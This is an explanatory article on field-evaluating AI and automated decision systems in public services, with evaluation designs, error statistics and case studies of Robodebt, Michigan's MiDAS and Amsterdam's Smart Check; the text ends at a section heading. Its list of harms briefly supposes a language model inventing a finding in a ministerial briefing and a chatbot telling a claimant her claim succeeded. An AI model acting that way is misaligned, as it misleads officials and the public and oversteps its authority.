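# Field evaluation of AI systems used in public services

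## What a field evaluation measures, and the main designs

Field evaluation measures how an AI system affects decisions and people once a public service uses it in ordinary work. In a technical test, by contrast, developers run the system on stored cases and count how often its answers match the recorded ones. Governments use such systems to pick claims for investigation, rank patients for treatment, advise judges on release and draft caseworkers' notes. Some use machine learning. Many are simpler risk scores, which rank people by the predicted chance of some event, and a few are fixed rules that a clerk could apply by hand. All of them raise much the same evaluation problems, because each one changes a decision about somebody.

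Good evidence of this kind is scarce. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe leaders who lack dependable evidence of what AI does in their organisations but must still decide whether to deploy it.

### Accurate predictions, unchanged outcomes

Since 2012 Wisconsin's education department has given schools a score for each pupil in grades 5 to 8, predicting whether the pupil will finish high school on time. The scores rank pupils well. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that nearly 97% of the pupils in the low-risk group graduated on time, against 70% of those in the high-risk group. But they estimated that a higher-risk label improved a pupil's chance of graduating on time by only 5%, with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. They suspect that schools lacked the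 guidance and money to use the warnings to help pupils.

Staff may also ignore the output. In 2005 several Swiss employment offices gave randomly chosen caseworkers a statistical system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare in different training and job programmes. The trial covered 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, found that caseworkers with the system chose programmes much as their colleagues did without it. Hardly anyone followed the recommendations, so their quality remained unknown.

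A vendor's accuracy figures may also not carry over to the field, because developers usually build a model on one population and customers run it on another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

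A system can also leave people worse off, and an evaluator has to decide beforehand which harms to look for:

- Wrong decisions: a grant officer trusts a mistaken fraud flag and rejects an eligible applicant.
- Unequal burdens: Perdomo and colleagues warn that the Wisconsin score may have put White pupils ahead of equally at-risk non-White pupils in the queue for help.
- Displaced work: nurses who answer false sepsis alerts have less time for everyone else.
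- Delay: one digital health service did well in a pilot and failed in a larger trial, because its few staff reached each patient later as numbers grew.
- Invented content: a language model summarises documents for a minister's briefing and adds a finding that none of them contains.
- Action outside the system's authority: an office allows a chatbot to explain the benefit rules, and the chatbot tells a claimant that her claim has succeeded.

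The choice of outcome measure can hide a harm. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used American score for enrolling patients in a health programme. The score appeared racially fair when its evaluators checked it against patients' medical costs. But Black patients faced barriers to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. When researchers measured illness more directly, they found a large racial disparity.

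### The comparison group

A system has harmed people if they would have fared better without it, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group of people or places handled without the system, and they use its results to estimate what would have happened in the system's absence. *Test and Learn*, a 2026 annex to the British Treasury's evaluation manual, uses the common term "counterfactual" for this estimate.

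Comparing one office's results before and after it introduces a system can mislead, because other conditions may change too. Suppose 40 of every 100 jobseekers at an employment office found work within six months in the year before it introduced a recommendation system, and 46 in the year after. Over the same period, neighbouring offices without the system went from 41 to 49 because employers were hiring. The office with the system gained two fewer per 100 jobseekers than its neighbours, so the best guess is that the system did slight harm. Statisticians call this calculation (6 − 8 = −2) a difference-in-differences estimate. It relies on the assumption that, without the system, results would have changed by the same amount in all the offices. Agencies also tend to buy new systems after a bad year, when results might have recovered anyway, and often alongside other reforms whose effects are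 hard to separate from the system's.

The result of an evaluation also depends on what the comparison group gets. An office without a risk score still uses priority categories, rules of thumb and staff judgement, all of which may be biased. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues compared individual risk scores with a cheaper method that ranks pupils using only facts about their schools and districts. They calculated that targeting help with the cheaper method would raise graduation at least as much. So a score can work better than no targeting and still be a poor purchase. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) claims more broadly that spending on screening more people helps more than spending on better prediction, unless the predictor explains either none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

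### The main designs

In a shadow test, an agency runs the system on live cases but keeps the output from anyone who could act on it. The test measures error rates on current cases with almost no risk to the people concerned, and would be a sensible way to catch a model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. It cannot show how staff would respond to the output, or whether using the system would make anyone better off.

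A randomised trial assigns people at random to be handled with or without the system. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so evaluators can attribute a later difference between them to the system. Trials can also randomise cases, members of staff or working days. An agency that has already given everyone access can still randomise who receives training or encouragement to use the system. A newer weakness is that people in the control group may use AI without authorisation, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the threats to such trials. If half the caseworkers without the official tool use their own chatbot, the trial is partly comparing one kind of AI with another.

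Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as offices or hospitals, to one arm or the other. It suits systems whose effects spill over between colleagues, who share tips, templates and caseloads. Clients of the same office resemble one another, so each additional client adds less information and the trial needs more people. If every office contributes 100 clients and the correlation between clients of one office is 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many people (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98) as one that randomises individuals.

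In a staged rollout, an agency introduces the system at some sites before others and compares the early sites with the later ones. If managers choose the order, the most eager or best-staffed offices may go first, making the system look more effective than it is. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this problem by randomizing the order in which sites get the system, until all of them have it. Analysts still have to adjust for general trends over time, because more sites have the system in later months. Once every site has the system, no comparison group is left for measuring harms that take years to appear.

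A natural experiment is a rule change, cut-off or chance assignment that nobody made for research but that creates a usable comparison. The Wisconsin estimate relied on cut-offs. The state sorts pupils into risk categories at fixed points on a continuous scale, so pupils just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike except for the label. Researchers call a comparison of these pupils a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only for pupils near the threshold. Because it compares one label with another, it also misses any effect the system has on all pupils alike.

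Observational monitoring means looking for harm in the records of ordinary use (complaints, appeals, overrides, deaths, processing times) without assigning anyone to a group. It costs little and can run for years, so it is well suited to detecting rare harms and drift, which is a change over time in the cases, the system or its use that alters the error rate. It is weak at establishing cause and effect. For example, a caseworker may use the system mainly for difficult clients, for reasons that are not recorded, and statistical adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded factors.

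### Counting errors

Whatever the design, evaluators usually sort results into a confusion matrix, a table that sets what the system predicted against what was true. Take 1,000 grant applications, 50 of them fraudulent:

| | Fraudulent (50) | Honest (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 95 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants. Yet only 40 of the 135 flagged applications, about 30%, are fraudulent, because honest applicants far outnumber fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% that a system would score by never flagging anyone. Evaluators can draw up the same table for the officer's final decision, which matters more to applicants. They can also make separate tables for each sex or ethnic group to see which groups the errors affect most.

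In the field, parts of the table are often blank. If officers investigate only flagged applications, nobody learns about the ten frauds the system missed unless someone checks a sample of the unflagged ones. Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

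Evaluators need to be careful with substitutes for the missing figures. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes a hypothetical trial of a fraud-flagging system that uses successful appeals as a sign of false positives. Officers with the system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, officers without it reject 5% of the same number, and applicants overturn the same share of rejections in both groups. The guidance takes this to suggest that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants, but the same share of twice as many rejections is twice as many mistakes. If applicants overturn, say, 4% of rejections in each group, officers without the system wrongly rejected at least 40 people and officers with it at least 80. These are minimums because some people who were wrongly rejected may not have appealed. The government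 might still accept the additional known mistakes in exchange for up to 960 more correct rejections.

### Uncertainty, and staff who do not use the system

Any estimate from a limited number of cases is partly luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if evaluators repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. For the difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual approximation is

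$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If 46% of 500 jobseekers find work with a system and 40% of another 500 find work without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 12.1 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, it runs from 4.1 to 7.9 points. The Wisconsin interval ran from −2% to 12%, which is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a large benefit. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that a system has no effect.

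This matters most for rare harms. If a trial of 1,000 cases finds no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 injured people a year in a service that handles a million cases annually. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard than usual for announcing a new causal effect. The result must be so strong that chance would produce it in fewer than one study in 200 if the system had no effect. This standard protects well against false claims of benefit, but evaluators looking for harm should be warier of it because more real harms will fail to meet a stricter standard.

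Intention to treat means comparing groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not staff used the system. Grouping people by what they actually received undoes the randomization. For example, a trial might give a system to 100 caseworkers, half of whom use it, and withhold it from another 100, all with equal caseloads. Suppose 50% of the users' clients find work, compared with 40% of the non-users' clients and 45% of the control group's. Comparing the groups as assigned shows no effect, because the rate in both is 45%. Comparing users with everyone else makes the system seem to add almost seven points, but this may be only because the better caseworkers tried it. Intention to treat can mislead when the question is harm. If few staff use a bad system, the comparison will make it look nearly harmless, but that finding no longer applies once managers require staff to use it.

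### Pragmatic trials

A sound trial may not show how well a system works in ordinary service. Medical researchers have long distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it works under usual ones. Most trials lie somewhere between. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, list nine features for designers to score from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic): eligibility, recruitment, setting, staff and resources, flexibility in delivering the treatment, pressure on participants to stick to it, intensity of follow-up, relevance of the main outcome to participants, and whether the analysis includes everyone. They describe a pragmatic trial as one that compares the treatment with usual care and analyses the results by intention to treat. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021),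 in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, adapted the scheme to trials whose participants are staff, which is closer to the situation of a caseworker with a new AI tool.

A trial of the grant-fraud system would score near 5 if it included all officers at typical offices, gave them the training they would get anyway, let them overrule or ignore the flags, and counted wrongful refusals from existing records. It would score near 1 if it recruited enthusiastic officers at one well-funded office, had a researcher remind them to check every flag, and measured how often they agreed with the software. The second trial could still show whether the flags can help at all, which the Swiss trial could not establish.

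Even a very pragmatic trial has limits. Liu and colleagues note that professionals who know they are in a study may pay more attention to a tool than they normally would. The result also applies to the particular arrangement tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about medical diagnosis, where a successful trial supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that was tested. This is a problem for software because suppliers update it. Evaluators can freeze the version during the trial to get a clear result, but the agency may have replaced that version by the time the results arrive. If they allow updates instead, they measure the service as the public receives it but can't tell which version caused any benefit or harm.

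## Automated debts in Australia and fraud findings in Michigan

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money for welfare benefits, under a scheme the public called Robodebt. From 2013 to 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse claimants of fraud. The agency later withdrew most of the accusations it rechecked.

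Both systems largely followed fixed rules that programmers had written for comparing two sets of records and acting on a mismatch, and neither needed machine learning. Anyone with a claimant's payslips and a calculator could have checked a result. Officials in both places still put the systems into full use without establishing how many people would be wrongly accused.

### How income averaging created a debt

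Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, tests income every fortnight. Earnings above a threshold reduce the payment for that fortnight, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. The tax office, however, gave Centrelink annual totals from employers. Take someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights without benefits, then loses the job and earns nothing in 13 fortnights on benefits:

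1. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year to the tax office.
2. Centrelink's software compares this with the income the person declared while on benefits, which was correctly zero, and finds a discrepancy.
3. If the person does not supply fortnightly figures, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.
4. It recalculates the benefits as if the person had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work, and demands the difference.

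Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Earnings of A$1,000 would cut it by A$400, so the person appears to owe 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 but actually owes nothing.

Averaging can also understate a debt. If the same person had secretly earned A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefits and nothing the rest of the year, the true debt would be A$7,800, but averaging would still produce A$5,200. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but people on benefits often have irregular pay. Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later public inquiry, noted in Austaxpolicy that it suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

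Centrelink had seldom used averaging before, and usually when the recipient agreed or other evidence showed steady pay. Staff also checked discrepancies by hand. *The Turnbull Government knew about discrepancies in data-matching system* (2017), a Guardian article, describes an internal analysis of 1.08 million discrepancies from the three years to mid-2014. About 15% of them, or 162,000, were not debts.

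Robodebt removed most of that checking and reversed the burden of proof. Recipients got a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, and had to enter old pay details online or get records from former employers, as BTW Media describes. If they did not, the department could treat the averaged figure as proof, even though it had legal powers to obtain the pay records itself. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

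### Australia's warnings, 2014 to 2019

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reconstructed what officials knew. Most of this chronology comes from its findings, as set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The main departments involved were Human Services, which ran Centrelink, and Social Services, which was responsible for policy.

- 2014, internal test and legal advice: Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then took the references to averaging out of the proposal, and the 2015 Cabinet submission promised no change in how the government calculated overpayments.
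- May and June 2015, pilot: Human Services tried a manual version on 1,000 people and then on 1,600 more. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The national programme began on 1 July anyway, and in November a manager stopped a written brief on the pilot from going to the head of the department.
- Early 2016, staff warning: Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. The online version went live in July. Taylor wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, and the Commission found that she failed to engage with the concerns.
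- December 2016 onwards, press and complaints: ministers saw the criticism and made the system easier to use, but kept averaging. The government also used the media to attack recipients who complained.
- March 2017, tribunal: Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor changed its general practice. Its appeals manager had not read the ruling, and told the Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).
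- April 2017, ombudsman: the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the planning and testing. But Social Services had at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation, and the Ombudsman relied on its assurance that the scheme was lawful.
- June 2017, consultants: PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report. The Commission concluded that the head of Human Services decided not to take delivery of it.
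- July 2017, deaths: the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew by then that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review.
- August 2018, outside lawyers: a law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Officials paid for it but never had it finalised, and the scheme continued.
- 2019, courts: two recipients sued in the Federal Court. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, gave an opinion that left it without an arguable defence. The government stopped averaging in November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

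The 95% figure would include differences of a few dollars, and the summary omits the number of cases compared. Still, the figure was reason enough to check how large the differences were before billing anyone.

The timing of these warnings matters because most people entered the scheme after the public outcry. In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017. Carney told ABC News (2023) that acting on his decisions might have limited the harm to a few hundred people. That seems too optimistic, since the scheme was already affecting tens of thousands when he made his first ruling. But acting on his decisions could have spared most of those who came later.

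Human Services defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Neither number measured accuracy. If someone did not reply and the software averaged their pay, the resulting debt counted towards the 80% whether or not they owed anything, so the false A$5,200 debt would have counted too.

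The Ombudsman's report provided another defence by finding that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. Tudge promoted this conclusion on Twitter, in a post quoted in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's "Deficient" Robo-Debt System*. The software could calculate a debt correctly if someone entered the right fortnightly figures, but the finding did not establish how often anyone had done so. From mid-2017 to mid-2020, Human Services used averaging in between 52% and 66% of debt calculations, depending on the year.

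Officials and ministers also argued that averaging was a long-standing practice, but staff had rarely used it without other evidence. They said they used it only as a last resort, which the Commission rejected as a defence because averaged pay could not prove a debt even then. They also said recipients had a chance to correct the figures, which amounts to saying that people who didn't answer had agreed. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, called the Commission's findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", according to The New Daily (2023). Another former minister, Stuart Robert, told the Commission that Cabinet solidarity had required him to defend the scheme. The Commission replied that solidarity did not require him to quote figures he knew could not be right.

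The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion. The Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the latest compensation. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). SBS put the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from tax and benefit income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* had described the bill before it was introduced.

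The Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose findings appear in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The agency found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. One of the two had intentionally misled colleagues while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared.

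### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency had been under pressure to catch more fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that mistakes and fraud had cost the state an estimated $260 million. The agency's MiDAS system, which began making findings in October 2013, compared claims with other records such as employers' wage reports. When the two conflicted, it opened an "issue" on the claim, sent a questionnaire, and established any overpayment and fraud penalty, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). The system could do this without a staff member making the decision.

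Many of the conflicts came from averaging. Suppose a worker earns $1,040 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, is laid off, and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of the claim. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating such conflicts as possible deliberate deception, although wage records can't show intent. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) described innocent people with fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

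The public warnings came later than in Australia:

- 2015, press: FOX 17, a local television station, began a series of reports on false accusations. The agency ended automated fraud decisions in August and said that autumn that employees would double-check the system's findings. This protected new claimants but did not clear people it had already accused.
- February 2016, appeals: the state auditor found that appeals had upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).
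- April 2016, auditor: a second audit found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Both audits reached the agency after the automated decisions had stopped, and could only help people get redress.
- December 2016, the agency's own review: it found that 93% of the automated fraud findings it had checked were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of every such case.
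- 2017, reform: the state agreed to sweeping changes, according to Bridge Michigan.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and the 93% error rate is based on only some of them. Open Minds put the number of people wrongly accused at 20,000 or more, which at that rate implies that the agency checked at least 21,500 cases.

A second review covered 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The gap between 47.5% and the first review's 93% is too large to be due to chance in groups this size. The cases or the standards for judging them must have differed, so neither figure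 is a safe estimate for all the findings.

In its defense, the agency had stopped the automated decisions before the 2016 audits, and its second review had upheld more than half the findings. It also said that the federal Department of Labor had disallowed quarterly averaging only after the agency had used it. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million and new leadership. These steps helped people whom the state had already accused, fined and in some cases forced to repay money. They do not explain why the agency let the system run for 22 months before checking its findings.

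### Complaints and appeals as a warning system

Complaints cost an agency nothing to collect and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how many people a system has harmed. The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the online system from November 2016 to March 2017, during the worst of the Robodebt publicity, according to an answer to the Parliament of Australia. Tens of thousands of people were affected, so this was fewer than 2 complaints for every 100 of them. Human Services itself received many more, enough to strain its complaints staff.

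Appeals were rarer. The University of Sydney (2023) reported Carney's estimate that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Counts of the rulings vary. Carney referred to 220 against the scheme. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the Commission, told parliament that the tribunal had found averaging wrong in 424 cases, out of more than 500 in all. If the scheme raised unlawful debts against roughly half a million people, even 500 cases would be only about one for every 1,000 of them.

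People who appeal are an unusual group because they have to receive and understand the notice, suspect a mistake, find old payslips and meet a deadline. Someone with a large debt and a helpful former employer is more likely to manage this than someone who is ill or homeless. In Michigan, defective notices kept people from appealing, so a fall in appeals could have meant that the service had got worse.

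Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal, and 160 of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if everyone who did not appeal owed the money, to 99.6%, if none of them did. An evaluator cannot narrow this range using the appeals alone.

A high reversal rate exaggerates how often decisions are wrong when the people who appeal are mainly those who know they are right. It can also reflect new evidence. The chief lawyer at Human Services told her superior that a reversed decision had involved no error, because the department had relied on the information it had at the time. A low rate can conceal wrong decisions when innocent people lose because they lack payslips, or when the tribunal accepts the same faulty method as the agency. The difficulty shows in Michigan, where appeals suggested that 92% of the fraud findings were wrong,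 close to the 93% in the first review but almost double the rate in the second.

An agency can also influence which cases reach a ruling. Five days after one of the women who sued Human Services filed her case, the department recalculated her debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that first-tier tribunal hearings were private and their decisions unpublished. By not appealing against its defeats, the department kept them out of public view, so other claimants and tribunal members did not learn of them.

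Appeals also don't reveal false negatives, because nobody complains that a system failed to catch them. MiDAS could later make fraud findings on only some kinds of pandemic benefit claims because nobody had programmed it to handle the rest, and claimants had no reason to report the gap.

The reasons a tribunal gives for its decision are often more useful than the rate at which appeals succeed. One carefully argued ruling held that annual pay cannot prove fortnightly income, and that reasoning applied to every debt that relied on averaging alone, whatever other tribunal members decided. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's 2021 statement that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing against them. An agency therefore needs someone who reads reversals for faults that other cases may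 share and has the authority to suspend similar decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of the head of Social Services.

### What a few hundred random cases would have shown

Before scaling up, either agency could have drawn 300 proposed debts or fraud findings at random, obtained the actual pay records, and had experienced staff decide each case without seeing the computer's answer. This is a small random audit, a check of cases picked by chance. The likely results, using the confidence interval for a single proportion, would have been:

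| True error rate | Errors expected among 300 cases | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| 20% | 60 | 15.5% to 24.5% |
| 47.5% | about 143 | 42% to 53% |
| 93% | 279 | 90% to 96% |

For a large programme, the precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the programme's size, so 300 cases would have given almost as precise an estimate for a million debts as for ten thousand. At Michigan's 93% error rate, even 30 cases would have been enough to reveal a serious problem. Australia's pilot included 2,600 people, far more than necessary, but its purpose was to test whether the process ran smoothly, which it could do even while producing false debts.

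Finding out the truth in each case is hard. Because 60% of the pilot group did not respond, reviewers could not have relied on recipients to send payslips and would have had to ask employers or banks. Michigan later found that employers often failed to provide weekly figures. If reviewers could not resolve 60 of the 300 cases and found 120 errors among the rest, the error rate would be between 40% and 60%, which would be more than enough to stop a launch. Reporting that range would be more honest than dropping the unresolved cases, which probably involve people with the worst records.

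Australian officials eventually used samples of this kind. Documents on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know describe a check of 2,150 cases for income apportionment, a related way of spreading pay across fortnights. Of the 1,117 relevant calculations, 714 (64%) had relied on apportionment.

Checking a sample would not have settled whether averaging was lawful, or measured the distress caused by a false demand. It might not have stopped Robodebt, because Human Services already had the 95% figure and went ahead. For a check to work, someone outside the programme has to receive the results, and the agency has to decide in advance what error rate would halt the launch. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle.

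## Amsterdam's welfare screening model, tested in shadow and then live

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Unlike the officials behind Robodebt and MiDAS, the city counted the people its model wrongly flagged before letting the model affect anyone. It then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, was dissatisfied with the results and ended the project.

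Amsterdam's caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. It hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than the caseworkers showed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

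### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature of an application, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds the contributions together. This lets staff see which facts pushed a score up. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

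The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision.

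The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. Officials admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one ethnic group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same through features that correlate with ethnicity. The training cases also differed from the population the model would screen, since more than half carried the label, while the manual process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

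### Four measures of fairness

Privacy law prevented the city from giving outsiders individual records, so the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals, as described in its *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the main results, including four error measures for the original model. If the model were fair by a given measure, that measure would be equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the table, a "sound" application is one that did not warrant investigation.

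| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with a sound application | 25.86% | 43.88% |

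These percentages are enough to rebuild the confusion matrix for each group. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 346, and 39.6% of those flags were wrong, which makes 137 people. Since these 137 were 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with sound applications, there must have been about 530 such applicants. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
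| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports received figures for the training and test data, the shadow test and the live pilot, but does not specify which of them these rates describe. The rebuilt table implies that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. These high rates fit the training and test data, where more than half the cases were labelled as deserving investigation. But the ratio of the two false positive shares (17.68 ÷ 13.70 = 1.29) fits the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for the shadow test. In either case, the 47% and 60% reflect the particular files and the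 people who labelled them, so they do not show how often each group makes mistakes in general.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and that each group should bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an evaluator has to check only the flagged applications and doesn't need to know how many of the unflagged ones were sound.

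No choice of threshold or training method could have equalised all four measures. Write *s* for the share of a group that the model flags, *d* for its false discovery rate and *b* for its base rate, the proportion of the group that deserves investigation. Then

$$\text{false positive share} = s \times d \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{s \times d}{1-b}$$

If two groups have the same false positive share but different base rates, the second formula divides the same number by different amounts and gives different false positive rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch 13.7%, the false positive rates would still have been about 26% for Dutch people and 34% for non-Dutch people, given base rates of 47% and 60%. A non-Dutch person with a sound application would therefore still have been more likely to be flagged.

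A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, though it can't eliminate bias by all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### The shadow test

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The city called this its pre-pilot.

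The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city then measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model's and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, which the city could not have learned by testing the model alone.

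### Reweighting the training data

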